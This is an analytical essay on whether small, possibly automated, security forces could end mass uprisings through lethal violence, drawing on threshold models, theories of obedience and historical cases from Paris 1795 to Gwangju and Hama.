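# Whether small automated forces could break mass protest through selective lethal violence

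## The claim and what would count as breaking a protest

A mass uprising is a protest movement large enough to threaten a government's hold on power. Governments respond with concessions, arrests, censorship and curfews, and some use gunfire. Political scientists have argued for decades about what the gunfire achieves. One claim is that a government can end a mass uprising with a small force, provided the force will kill. If this is true, a modest machine force (armed machines, remotely operated or autonomous, that replace some or all human enforcers) could do what once took an army, because machines do not refuse orders.

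Part of the dispute comes from ambiguous terms. To "end" an uprising can mean clearing a square the same day or ruling without further unrest for another thirty years, and "small" can refer to the number of soldiers or the number of deaths.

### Numbers or willingness to kill

People who think a protest's size determines its outcome start from the fact that security forces are a tiny fraction of any population. A large enough crowd can overwhelm them physically. It can outlast them, since soldiers need rest and relief while strikes drain the treasury. It can also win them over, because the more of the country turns out, the more likely a soldier is to have a relative in the crowd. The best-known figure on this side is the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population at a movement's peak. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some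 Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency and not a law. Larger movements do win more often, but Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%.

The opposing view is that protesters, unlike members of an army, each decide for themselves whether to stay. Suppose soldiers kill 80 people in a crowd of 50,000. The average risk of death is 1 in 625, which a committed protester might accept, but the people nearest the guns face a far higher risk. They also cannot know when the firing will stop, and they have no way to get 50,000 strangers to promise to stay. On this view, a crowd ten times as large would also run, because each person responds to their own chance of being killed next.

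Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, come close to this position. They argue that regimes often keep enough capacity to repress unarmed and disorganised crowds, especially while the crowds are small, so a government has in effect permitted any protest that grows large. In their reading of the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, security forces dispersed demonstrators when ordered to, and repression collapsed because governments chose not to give the order. But they add that a government cannot repress a protest already under way if its elites or its military refuse to take part. Both the rulers who give the order and the soldiers who carry it out must therefore be willing to kill.

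Recent events support both sides. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, judges that nonviolent resistance has become less effective since about 2012 and points to the mass repression in Iran. Thaler also lists youth-led protests that brought down governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar.

### Why people join a crowd, and why they leave it

Both positions rest on what people expect others to do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives the standard account, in which each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows because the chance of arrest falls.

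Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter, even though the two crowds have almost identical preferences.

In general terms, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then

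r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people have joined so far, the total at the next step is everyone whose threshold is 60% or less. Growth stops when F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or less, equals r, the share who have already joined.

The model takes people's preferences as given, so a shooting has to be represented as a change in thresholds. If fear raises every threshold in the original crowd of 100 by just one, the instigator waits for somebody else to go first, and nobody riots. But if the shooting happens in the altered crowd, which produced a single rioter, and kills a cousin of one of the two people with threshold 2, anger might lower that person's threshold to 1. All 100 would then riot. Real killings presumably frighten some people and enrage others, and the result depends on a distribution of thresholds that neither the government nor the organisers can see.

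People cannot see how many others oppose their government, partly because opponents hide their views. Timur Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that East Europeans concealed their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible. Opposition could then grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. A killing can prolong that concealment if each person concludes that the neighbours will now stay indoors, or end it if people see at a funeral how many of their neighbours are angry.

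In *Backlash*, Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025) count 91 articles on "backlash", by which they mean repression that spurs wider participation or greater effort in dissent. Backfire is slightly stricter, because the repression must bring more people, allies or defectors to the opposition than it deters. A crackdown that enrages thousands has not backfired if it frightens a larger number into staying at home.

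The threshold account has two limitations. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, point out that protest can also work like a public good, so someone who expects a big turnout may stay home. Slantchev and Matush object that models of cascading protest leave out the government's choice of response, especially in the early days when the crowd is small.

Another difficulty with safety in numbers is that Granovetter's reasoning concerns arrest, and police can arrest only so many people in a day. A larger crowd is still safer for each member if a force will kill a certain number and then stop, but size offers much less protection if the force will keep firing until the street is empty. Much of the disagreement between the two positions is about which of these describes real security forces.

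### Dispersal, demobilisation and regime survival

Whether force has broken a protest depends on how success is measured. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, 50,000 protesters occupy the capital's main square. The president sends 2,000 soldiers, who open fire and kill 80 people, and by midnight the square is empty. The government has achieved dispersal, which means driving a crowd from the place it occupies within hours or days.

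The funerals draw crowds in twelve towns, so the same 2,000 soldiers, spread evenly, now number fewer than 170 per town. Dockworkers strike, and marches continue all winter. The crackdown has failed to achieve demobilisation, which means that protest stays low for months or years afterwards. In the spring, two garrisons stay in their barracks, the general staff abandons the president, and the opposition forms a government. The crackdown has therefore also failed to secure regime survival, which refers to the ruling group and not to one leader. If the generals had only replaced the president with one of their own, the regime would have survived.

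A government can survive years of unrest, or lose power in a palace coup while the streets are quiet. Slantchev and Matush point out that repression can make dissent much worse and still improve a regime's chances of survival. Increased dissent alone is therefore poor evidence that the rulers chose badly for their own goals.

A force ratio is the number of security personnel deployed per protester or per thousand inhabitants, so the same deployment can have two very different ratios. In the invented case, there was one soldier for every 25 protesters in the square, but one for every 5,000 inhabitants across the country, or 0.2 per thousand. Neither ratio measures how thinly the soldiers were spread once protest reached twelve towns.

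Troops can clear a place in an afternoon, but keeping it clear requires a holding force, the personnel who stay to control it after the crowd has gone. Holding many places can require a very large force. Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence* (2006), a study of civil wars, describes one part of the occupied Soviet Union where the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties across 43,000 square miles and more than 1,500 villages and collective farms. Partisans returned when the troops left. Those partisans were armed, so the figures do not apply directly to unarmed protest, but a government facing marches in many towns also has trouble keeping forces in all of them at once.

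### Whom a force kills, and how many

Selective violence is force aimed at particular people because of what they did or who they are, as when a government kills a known strike leader. Indiscriminate violence is force against anyone in a particular place or group. The difference matters because a threat deters people only if obeying it makes them safer. A person who is as likely to die at home as on a march has little reason to stay home.

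Kalyvas concludes from this that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war, but calls this a conjecture because nobody has good comparisons of similar places with and without such violence. Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that governments use it anyway, partly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. It is uncertain how far the conjecture applies to protest. Unarmed protesters, unlike frightened villagers in a civil war, usually have no rival army to turn to for protection. Kalyvas accepts that random violence may work for a dictator who faces no rival army, by pushing people into passivity.

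Gunfire into a crowd fits poorly into the distinction between selective and indiscriminate violence. It is indiscriminate because it hits whoever is in the square, but people can avoid it by staying away, so it deters them in some of the same ways as selective violence. Evidence about the shelling of villages is therefore a weak guide to the effects of shooting at demonstrations.

Violence can be selective and still kill many people. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 chosen individuals in a decade and a half. The size of a force also doesn't determine how many people it kills, since a few hundred soldiers can kill a great many and an army can occupy a capital while killing hardly anyone.

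A "limited but ruthless" crackdown can mean one with few troops, few deaths or carefully chosen victims, and a case that fits one meaning may not fit the others. Hama in 1982, Beijing in 1989 and Andijan in 2005 are obvious candidates, but each needs separate checks of the size of the force and the number of dead.

### What automation would change

Defection means that soldiers, police or commanders refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. These acts have very different consequences, and the 2025 article *Disaggregating Defection* treats them separately. It finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to trigger large-scale defection, but only of certain kinds.

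Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia all lost power because their troops would not fire on their people. A ruler with autonomous weapons, he said, would have "an army that will never refuse an order".

Automation most directly affects one of the ways a crowd can beat a force, which is by winning it over. Protesters cannot persuade a drone to hold its fire. A government could also do without the extra troops it deploys in case some disobey, which is the most straightforward reason to expect a machine force to be smaller than a human one. People would still give the orders, maintain the machines and run the ministries, and they could refuse.

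Even if soldiers obey orders to shoot protesters, the killing may not end the uprising. Machines might have changed the result where soldiers refused to fire, but where soldiers fired as ordered and protest still grew, more obedient shooters would not obviously have helped the government. The historical record helps in judging the claim about machines only to the extent that it shows which of these situations occurred.

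### Questions to ask of every case

- How many troops did the government deploy? The count should include those held in reserve or posted elsewhere to keep order, and not only the units that fired.
- How many people did they face, both in the crowd and in the wider population?
- In how many places did people protest at the same time?
- How many people did the force kill, over how many days, and did it choose them individually?
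- How many soldiers, police or commanders refused, and in what way? A low figure can mislead, because rulers who expect refusal may never give the order.
- What followed after a week, after a year and after ten years?

Judging whether shooting broke a protest within weeks requires a baseline, because protests fade even when nobody shoots. Cantoni and colleagues examined 1.2 million protest events from 1980 to 2020, sorted by computer from news reports, and picked out movements lasting at least ten days. Five days after a movement's peak, the number of cities protesting had fallen on average to 40% of the maximum. It was 30% after ten days and below 20% after twenty. The fall in the first week was somewhat steeper in autocracies and weak democracies than in mature democracies, which is consistent with crackdowns having some effect, but the overall pattern was similar. If a government opens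 fire at the peak and the streets are mostly quiet three weeks later, the protest might have faded almost as much without the shooting. Normal fading is a weaker explanation for outcomes after one year or ten years, though wars, elections and economic crises also affect the ten-year outcome.

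## Early shootings of crowds and the theory that rule rests on obedience, 1795 to 1979

### Paris, October 1795

The classic case of a small force breaking a larger uprising took place in Paris on 5 October 1795, or 13 Vendémiaire in the revolutionary calendar. Between 25,000 and 30,000 royalists and their allies rose against the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament. The Convention had about 6,000 defenders, 4,500 of them regular soldiers, and 40 cannon under General Napoleon Bonaparte. The main fighting lasted about two hours. Around 300 insurgents died, and the defenders lost 90 men dead or wounded. The historian Thomas Carlyle later wrote of a "whiff of grapeshot", and the phrase has come to stand for the idea that a government can end a revolution within hours if it is willing to fire.

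Only about 7,000 of the insurgents joined the main assault, so the two sides were nearly equal where they met. Many of the attackers belonged to the National Guard, the citizen militia, and carried muskets. Because this was a battle, it is weak evidence about what happens when soldiers fire on people who cannot fire back.

The evening before, General Menou, who then commanded the defence, had about 5,000 soldiers and orders to disarm the district at the centre of the revolt. One of his generals reported sick and another refused to advance. Menou negotiated, accepted a promise that the rebels would disarm, and withdrew. The rebels then called on the rest of Paris to join them. Menou's force was almost as large as Bonaparte's, but it failed because its commanders did not want to fight. Bonaparte also had the cannon, so willingness to fight was not the only difference.

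The crowd dispersed completely, and no crowd in Paris brought down another government until 1830. The regime did not last as long. The Convention gave way within weeks to the Directory, a five-man executive. When royalists did well in the 1797 elections, the Directory overturned the result with the support of about 30,000 soldiers, five times the number that had defended the Convention. In 1799 Bonaparte, one of the generals the government had relied on to survive its crowds, overthrew the Directory.

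### Amritsar, April 1919

The force at Amritsar, in the Punjab province of British India, was much smaller. On 13 April 1919 Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led about fifty riflemen into the Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed public ground. Some people had gathered there to protest against the Rowlatt Act, which allowed detention without trial, and others had come to the city for a festival. Most estimates of the crowd lie between 10,000 and 20,000, or 200 to 400 people for each rifleman. Dyer gave no warning, and his men fired for about ten minutes. The official count was 379 dead. Other estimates are as high as 700, and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, estimated about 1,000.

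Dyer's aim was demobilisation rather than dispersal. The ground had few exits, and most of the crowd could not leave. He told the official inquiry that he could probably have cleared the ground without shooting, and that he had wanted to make an impression on the whole of the Punjab.

Dyer's defenders believed that he had achieved it. The city stayed quiet, the unrest in the province died down within weeks, and on 18 April Mohandas Gandhi suspended the national campaign against the act. But several other things could explain the quiet:

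- Amritsar had already been calm for two days. The worst violence came on 10 April, when troops fired on a crowd and rioters then killed five Europeans.
- The massacre did not stop unrest elsewhere at once. On 14 April rioters burned public buildings in Gujranwala, another Punjabi town, and British aircraft bombed it.
- The government imposed martial law from 15 April, with floggings, mass arrests and press censorship. Dyer alone had more than a thousand soldiers in Amritsar, so the holding force was many times larger than the party that fired.
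- Gandhi called off the campaign because his own followers had turned violent.

The majority of the official inquiry did not accept that Dyer had saved the province from rebellion.

The political damage came later and outside the Punjab. Censorship delayed the news, but by the end of May the poet Rabindranath Tagore had renounced his knighthood in protest. In 1920 the army removed Dyer from his command, the House of Lords voted in his support, and readers of a London newspaper raised a large sum for him. Many Indians who had hoped for reform within the empire found the British reaction as damning as the shooting. That summer Gandhi began a campaign of non-cooperation, asking Indians to boycott courts, schools and elections and to give up their titles. The massacre was one of the campaign's main grievances, alongside the Allies' treatment of the Ottoman caliph.

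This looks like backfire, although it was spread across the country and took more than a year to develop. Yet British rule survived the campaign and lasted until 1947, by which time a world war had exhausted Britain and much else had changed. A ruler who cared only about the next few months in one province might have considered Amritsar a success, but one who wanted Indian cooperation for another generation could not have.

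### Russia in 1905 and 1917

Russian troops also fired as ordered in St Petersburg on 22 January 1905, when tens of thousands of workers marched towards the Winter Palace with a petition for the tsar. The official toll was about 130 dead, and most historians think the true figure was higher. The troops dispersed the marchers within the day.

The strikes then spread far beyond the reach of those troops. More than 400,000 workers across the empire stopped work that month. In October a general strike halted the railways, and Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament. He had considered a military dictatorship instead, but by several accounts the grand duke he wanted to lead it refused. The shootings thus failed to demobilise the country because workers kept striking and the ruling circle was unwilling to answer them with force alone. Some forces mutinied, most famously on the battleship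 *Potemkin*, but enough units obeyed to crush an armed rising in Moscow in December and pacify the countryside over the next two years, and the regime survived for twelve years after the 1905 massacre.

Its collapse in March 1917 (February in the Russian calendar) took a different form. The capital, by then called Petrograd, had a garrison of at least 160,000 soldiers, a far larger force than the one at Amritsar. Strikes over bread and the war brought out perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 people, or at most two strikers for every soldier. On 11 March troops obeyed an order to shoot and killed dozens of people. The next morning soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, some of whom had done the shooting, mutinied and killed their commander. By nightfall more than 60,000 soldiers had joined the revolt. The army's most senior generals then advised the tsar to abdicate, which he did on 15 March.

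In Petrograd the soldiers stopped obeying first, and the ruling circle followed. The garrison's size did not help, which is a problem for the idea of a reserve against refusal, meaning extra troops deployed because some may not obey. Extra troops are useful when refusals are isolated, because a loyal unit can replace a disloyal one, but here refusals encouraged more refusals. A soldier who mutinies alone faces execution but probably escapes it if he mutinies with 60,000 others, so Granovetter's account of how people join a riot applies equally well to soldiers in a barracks. The crowd still contributed, since without the strikes nobody would have ordered the soldiers to fire.

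### Tehran, September 1978

In 1978, shootings of protesters in Iran helped create a cycle of protest against the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, because mourning ceremonies for the dead led to new demonstrations. In January, security forces killed protesters in the religious city of Qom. Estimates of the dead range from 5 to 300. Shia Muslims hold a commemoration forty days after a death, and on the fortieth day mourners demonstrated in several cities. In Tabriz, police closed a mosque to prevent the ceremony, riots followed, and at least 14 people died.

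On 8 September 1978, hours after the government had declared martial law, soldiers fired on demonstrators in Jaleh Square in Tehran. They killed 64 people there and 24 elsewhere in the city. Opponents of the shah spread reports that thousands had died, and many Iranians believed them.

The troops cleared the square, and for some weeks martial law made large marches rarer in the capital. Opposition moved into workplaces. Refinery workers struck, then civil servants and bank staff, and by late autumn the strikes had cut off most of Iran's oil exports. Soldiers can frighten people into leaving a square much more easily than they can frighten engineers into running a refinery well. In December millions marched in processions that the government had permitted. The shah left in January 1979, and on 11 February the military command declared itself neutral.

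All three groups contributed to this outcome at different times. The population went on strike first. The ruling circle wavered throughout, appointing a conciliatory prime minister in August, imposing martial law in September and installing a military government in November. The shah later wrote that a sovereign could not save his throne by shedding his countrymen's blood. That explanation flatters him, since his troops had already killed hundreds, but he does seem to have held back from killing on a much larger scale. Desertion grew over the winter, but the army as a whole gave way only after the shah had left. Iran is therefore poor evidence that soldiers will refuse to shoot, though it better supports the idea that obedient soldiers may not be enough to keep a ruler in power.

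### Hume, Sharp and Arendt

A long tradition in political thought treats such collapses as showing that every government rests on the obedience of the people it rules. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, an essay of 1741, Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He reasoned that "force is always on the side of the governed" because they are far more numerous, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs about whether a government serves their interests and has a right to rule.

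Hume extended this to military despotisms, though there a ruler could apparently ignore the opinion of everyone but his guards, at least for a time. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent action, turned the idea into a practical doctrine in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp argued that a ruler's power comes from authority, manpower, skills, material resources, the habits and beliefs that make people obey, and the ability to punish. Each of these depends on other people's cooperation, including punishment, which police, jailers and soldiers have to carry out. Fear produces obedience only if people would rather obey than suffer the penalty. Sharp insisted that they can choose the penalty, and that the ruler loses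 power if enough of them do. Sharp also argued that violence against people who remain nonviolent tends to hurt the government by shocking bystanders, hardening the resisters and unsettling the men carrying it out. Sharp called this effect "political jiu-jitsu", and later writers usually call it backfire.

The German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing "power" from "violence", words that most people use interchangeably. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1969) defines power as the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence relies on implements, which multiply the strength of whoever holds them. Power therefore always needs numbers, while violence can up to a point do without them. In its extreme form, power sets everyone against one person, and violence does the reverse.

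Arendt therefore argued that governments had always been so much better armed than their subjects that further improvements in weapons made hardly any difference, and revolutions had succeeded anyway. She was disagreeing with Franz Borkenau, who, writing in 1937 about the defeat of the Spanish revolution, had concluded that modern military machinery was ending the age in which revolutions could run their own course. In Arendt's view, a government's superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, their weapons change hands, as happened within hours in Hungary in 1956. Iran's revolution later bore her out, succeeding even though the country's army was among the best equipped in the region.

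Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave owners, outnumbered by their slaves, relied on solidarity among themselves. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She thought only this could overturn the dominance of power over violence. She took the possibility seriously, and Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the text, had already cited a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". Recent writers have returned to the passage, including Berkowitz (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*.

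### Do numbers matter, or only obedience?

The theory starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that one person cannot coerce a country without help. This does not mean that a ruler needs help from most of the country. Hume's sultan needed his guards, and Arendt conceded that a tyrant's helpers in violence may be rather few. Sharp's stronger conclusion, that the population at large can withdraw a ruler's power, also requires that the ruler depend on the particular people who withdraw their help.

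That premise held in Iran, where the state depended on oil revenue and oil workers struck. It held only in part in India. The soldiers who fired at Amritsar were Gurkhas and Indians, and Indian clerks, policemen and taxpayers kept the government running. British rule could hardly have continued if all of them had stopped cooperating, but most kept cooperating, and the campaign of 1920 to 1922 ended with the British still in control.

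Large protests can also succeed by winning soldiers over, as in Petrograd, but perfectly obedient machines would prevent this. A government with such machines would still be vulnerable if large numbers of people stopped doing work it needs. Only automating that work, or having a source of income that needs few workers, could remove that vulnerability. The cases up to 1979 therefore suggest that the obedience of the armed force largely decided who controlled the streets, while the number of people taking part mattered more for whether the country kept functioning.

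Arendt's own text supports a similar division. She plainly thought that a government willing to kill without limit could destroy an unarmed movement. In a direct clash between violence and power, she wrote, the result is "hardly in doubt", and Gandhi's methods would have led to "massacre and submission" had he faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany. But Bernstein points out in *Violence* that she also held up Denmark's resistance to the deportation of its Jews as an example of what nonviolent action could achieve even against the Nazis.

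Arendt argued that violence can destroy power but cannot create it, and that terror dissolves every kind of organised cooperation, including the kind the state relies on. She suspected that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they saw that continuing it would lead to "paralysis of the whole country", not to an insurrection. This is hard to reconcile with her passage on robot soldiers. If the robots only shoot, their owner can kill anyone but still has a paralysed country to run. To "eliminate the human factor completely", the owner would also need machines that grow food, repair other machines and collect information, which is much more demanding than replacing the riflemen at Amritsar.

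### The inverted U

Theories of obedience explain how repression can fail, but they explain little about how failure varies with the amount of repression. By the late 1960s political scientists were using statistics to study that relationship. They hypothesized that moderate repression inflames opposition while extreme repression deters it, so that a graph of unrest against repression forms an inverted U. This is an early version of the threshold effect, in which violence beyond some level lowers resistance instead of raising it.

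Feierabend, Nesvold and Feierabend (1970) reasoned in *Political Coerciveness and Turmoil* that coercion frustrates people, which makes them more aggressive, but also frightens them out of acting on their aggression. A permissive government provokes little anger, while an extremely coercive one provokes a great deal but can suppress the reaction. A government in the middle angers people but does too little to stop them from acting.

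To test this, they scored 73 countries on a six-point scale of coerciveness for each year from 1945 to 1966, using voting rights, press censorship, treatment of opposition parties, civil rights and the conduct of the executive. They compared the averages with an index of political instability that covered events from strikes to civil wars. Instability rose with coerciveness, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A measure that allows for a curve gave 0.69. This is only modest evidence for the inverted U, because such a measure usually fits at least slightly better than a straight line. They called their finding ambiguous.

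Inconsistency mattered more, as countries whose level of coercion fluctuated were much more unstable, with a correlation of 0.67. Among highly coercive countries, six of the ten with steady policies were stable, compared with three of the thirteen whose policies fluctuated. Once countries are sorted this way, the falling side of the curve almost disappears. Among the steady countries, average instability was 11,115 for the highly coercive and 11,091 for the moderately coercive, on an index that ran from about 3,000 for Luxembourg to over 18,000 for Indonesia. The shah's changes of course in 1978 fit the finding on inconsistency better than the inverted U. But unrest can also cause a government to change course, and correlations over two decades cannot show which came first.

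Other early studies gave the hypothesis further but qualified support. Bwy's *Political Instability in Latin America*, a 1968 study of twenty republics, used defence spending to measure force. Feierabend and colleagues report that the curve was striking for spontaneous violence such as riots but did not appear for organised violence, which was more dangerous to a government. Gurr's *A Causal Model of Civil Strife* (1968) compared 114 countries and colonies. In work published the following year, Gurr also found a curve between the size of the security forces and the amount of strife. When he weighted the forces by their past loyalty, the curve became a straight line.

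The association Gurr found between middling forces and unrest may have arisen because many of those forces were unreliable, rather than because a middling amount of force enrages people. If so, a small force that always obeyed might avoid the increased unrest. The evidence for this is thin, however, because armies with a record of disloyalty usually have a record of coups, and countries that have coups tend to have other kinds of strife as well.

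None of these studies measured what happens after soldiers shoot into a crowd. They used censorship laws and defence budgets, which reflect how a country is governed over years, and a correlation between countries cannot show how one population will respond to one massacre. Zhukov (2023), whose data cover violence within 71 countries, makes the same criticism of most tests of the idea.

The hypothesis also left the threshold unspecified. The official toll at Amritsar was more than two deaths for every thousand inhabitants of the city. In Tehran, with about 4.5 million people, the killings of 8 September came to roughly one death for every 50,000. A believer in the inverted U could therefore place Amritsar above the threshold and Tehran below it. But many Iranians thought that thousands had died in Tehran, and they went on strike anyway. A believer could reply that thousands were still too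 few, but without a threshold set in advance, the hypothesis can be made to fit any failure.

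## Gwangju and Hama, 1980 to 1982

Within three years of the shah's fall, two other governments sent elite troops into rebellious cities. South Korean paratroopers killed demonstrators in Gwangju in May 1980 and lost control of the city after four days. Syrian forces besieged Hama in February 1982 and killed thousands of residents, and the city stayed quiet for 29 years. The two revolts were of different kinds, and neither government won with a small force, so the contrast is weak evidence for a threshold effect, even though the Syrian government killed a far larger share of the population.

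### Gwangju: the paratroopers lose the city

Major General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the South Korean army in December 1979, two months after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. Students protested against military rule the following spring. The protests grew very large, but the police contained them without the army, according to a United States Government statement (1989). On 17 May 1980 Chun's group nonetheless extended martial law to the whole country, closed the universities and arrested opposition leaders. One of them, Kim Dae-jung, came from the region around Gwangju, a city of about 730,000 people.

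The next morning about 30 paratroopers confronted some 200 students at a university gate in Gwangju. By late afternoon 686 paratroopers faced around 2,000 demonstrators in the city centre. The soldiers clubbed and bayoneted people, including many passers-by. The first person they killed was a deaf 29-year-old man who had not been demonstrating.

The army sent reinforcements, but the crowds grew faster. By 20 May the army had 3,400 special forces soldiers in the city, according to the chronology in Gwangju News' *MAY 18* (2020). The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (7)* (1980) put the number of people fighting the paratroopers on 19 May at 50,000, though other accounts give much lower figures. On 20 May drivers who had seen the beatings drove about 200 taxis, buses and trucks in procession towards the provincial government offices. Soldiers fired into a crowd at the railway station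 that night and into the crowd outside the provincial offices the following afternoon. Residents then raided armouries in nearby towns. South Korea had conscription, so many of the men already knew how to use the weapons. By evening the troops had withdrawn to the outskirts.

The violence became more severe each day, and the revolt kept growing. *May 18 Truth Commission, “Soldiers Fired at Least 50 Shots”* (Yun, 2023) reports an official commission's finding that 10% of those injured on 18 May were left with serious disabilities. The share rose to 13%, 19% and 31% over the next three days. The commission also found that soldiers opened fire more than fifty times during the uprising, in at least twenty places, so disobedience cannot explain why the paratroopers lost the city.

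At Gwangju, a small force that was willing to kill made the revolt larger within days, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. A defender of the claim could reply that the soldiers began with clubs, which enraged people without frightening them enough, and that the mass shooting came too late. Numbers alone do not explain the failure. Even if the crowd was 50,000 strong, there were about 15 people for each paratrooper, far fewer than each of Dyer's riflemen faced at Amritsar. But Dyer's men shot at a trapped crowd and then left, while the paratroopers were trying to control a whole city for days, and its residents had time to find weapons.

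### The force that retook Gwangju

For five days the army blockaded the city while a committee of clergy, lawyers and professors tried to negotiate. Protest spread to Mokpo, Naju and other towns in the province, but had died down in most of them by 24 May. More than 20,000 soldiers reportedly helped suppress the uprising (The Korea Times, 2020). That is about 27 for every thousand inhabitants of Gwangju, compared with fewer than 5 when only the paratroopers were there.

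The army attacked before dawn on 27 May. According to the army's own account, as summarised in the Country Studies reference handbooks, it crushed the revolt in less than two hours and arrested 1,740 people. The committees had already collected some of the rebels' weapons, and only dozens of armed people made a last stand in the provincial offices. Special forces in ordinary army uniforms carried out the final assault, then handed over to the 20th Division, one of the few regular units with riot training. Thus only part of the force stormed the buildings, while most of the soldiers were there to seal off the city and hold it afterwards.

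The martial law authorities announced that 144 civilians, 22 soldiers and 4 policemen had died. Other soldiers had killed 13 of the 22 by mistake. The official civilian toll later rose to 166, of whom 135 died of gunshot wounds, and another 76 people are missing and presumed dead. Some estimates range from 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. Gwangju News points out that the city recorded over 2,000 more deaths than usual that month.

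There is no record of an army unit changing sides, but some of the police disobeyed. Ahn Byung-ha, the provincial police chief, refused an order to open fire. The military authorities removed and tortured him, and he died eight years later. They also disciplined other officers, some for disobeying orders. *21 Police Officers Who Protected Citizens During the May 18 Democratic Uprising*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes these officers' rehabilitation forty years later. The police disobedience had little effect on the outcome because the army had taken over the repression.

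### From the uprising to the trials

The crackdown worked for several years. Chun became president in late summer 1980 and faced no comparable challenge until 1987. But Gwangju became one of the student movement's main grievances. Many activists also blamed the United States, because an American general headed the joint command that included some South Korean units.

In June 1987 huge demonstrations spread across the country after police tortured a student to death and Chun refused to allow direct presidential elections. Chun prepared to use troops, then held back, and his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, promised direct elections. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) classifies the army's response in 1980 as repression and its response in 1987 as a "loyalty shift", in which an army declines to use large-scale force for the ruler. For 1987 it also records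 a transition to democracy within three years.

It is hard to say how much the memory of Gwangju contributed. By several accounts, some commanders feared a repeat. But Washington was also pressing Chun not to use troops, Seoul was due to host the 1988 Olympics, and office workers had joined the students in the streets.

Even then the ruling group kept the presidency for another five years. Roh, who had helped Chun seize power, won the election of December 1987 after the opposition split its vote between two candidates. His government expressed regret over Gwangju in April 1988, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. In August 1996 a court convicted both men of military insurrection, treason and corruption. *The Legal Aftermath of Kwangju* examines the case. An appeals court reduced Chun's death sentence to life imprisonment and gave Roh 17 years, and the president pardoned both in December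 1997. Chun's group had thus obtained about seven years of demobilisation and nearly thirteen years in office, while its leaders spent two years in prison, an outcome some rulers would accept.

### Hama: an armed rising and a siege

The revolt in Hama was armed from its first hours. Sunni Islamist groups linked to the Muslim Brotherhood had been fighting President Hafez al-Assad's government since 1976. In June 1980, after they nearly assassinated Assad, soldiers killed several hundred Islamist prisoners in their cells. The government made membership of the Brotherhood a capital offence the following month. In April 1981 troops killed at least 300 people in Hama in reprisal for attacks on nearby villages. Killing on that scale did not subdue the city, which rose again ten months later.

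On the night of 2 February 1982 an army patrol came across the hideout of the local guerrilla commander by chance, and he called for a general uprising. Hundreds of insurgents attacked police posts and officials' homes. By daybreak they had killed about 70 leading members of the ruling Baath party and declared Hama liberated. Patrick Seale, Assad's biographer, put the besieging force at 12,000. The troops took a week to regain control of the city and about two more to hunt down the insurgents. Shelling and demolition destroyed much of Hama, by some estimates two-thirds of it.

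Hama had roughly 200,000 inhabitants, so there were about 60 soldiers for every thousand of them, more than twice the ratio in the retaking of Gwangju. The government had sealed off the city, and for decades it punished open discussion of what had happened there. Estimates of the dead therefore vary enormously:

- Western diplomats, in their first reports: about 1,000
- Human Rights Watch, in 1990: 5,000 to 10,000
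- Robert Fisk, a British journalist who reached Hama during the siege: 10,000, later revised to 20,000
- Amnesty International: 10,000 to 25,000
- The Syrian Human Rights Committee, an opposition group in exile: over 25,000, and elsewhere 30,000 to 40,000
- Rifaat al-Assad, the president's brother and a commander of the assault, in a reported boast: 38,000
- The Syrian Network for Human Rights, in 2022: about 40,000, with another 17,000 missing

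Rifaat may have had reason to exaggerate, since a higher number made him more frightening. But even 5,000 deaths in Hama would be one for every 40 inhabitants, compared with one for every 4,400 in Gwangju, going by the official civilian toll.

### Units chosen for loyalty and sect

Most people in Hama were Sunni Muslims, as were most Syrians and most of the army's conscripts. The government relied heavily on the Defence Companies, a paramilitary force under Rifaat al-Assad. Its members were mainly Alawites, the Assad family's religious minority. They had few relatives in Hama, and many believed that their own community would suffer if the government fell. The insurgents had strengthened that belief by murdering Alawites, including dozens of cadets at an artillery school in Aleppo in 1979. There were reports of individual desertions, but no major unit changed sides.

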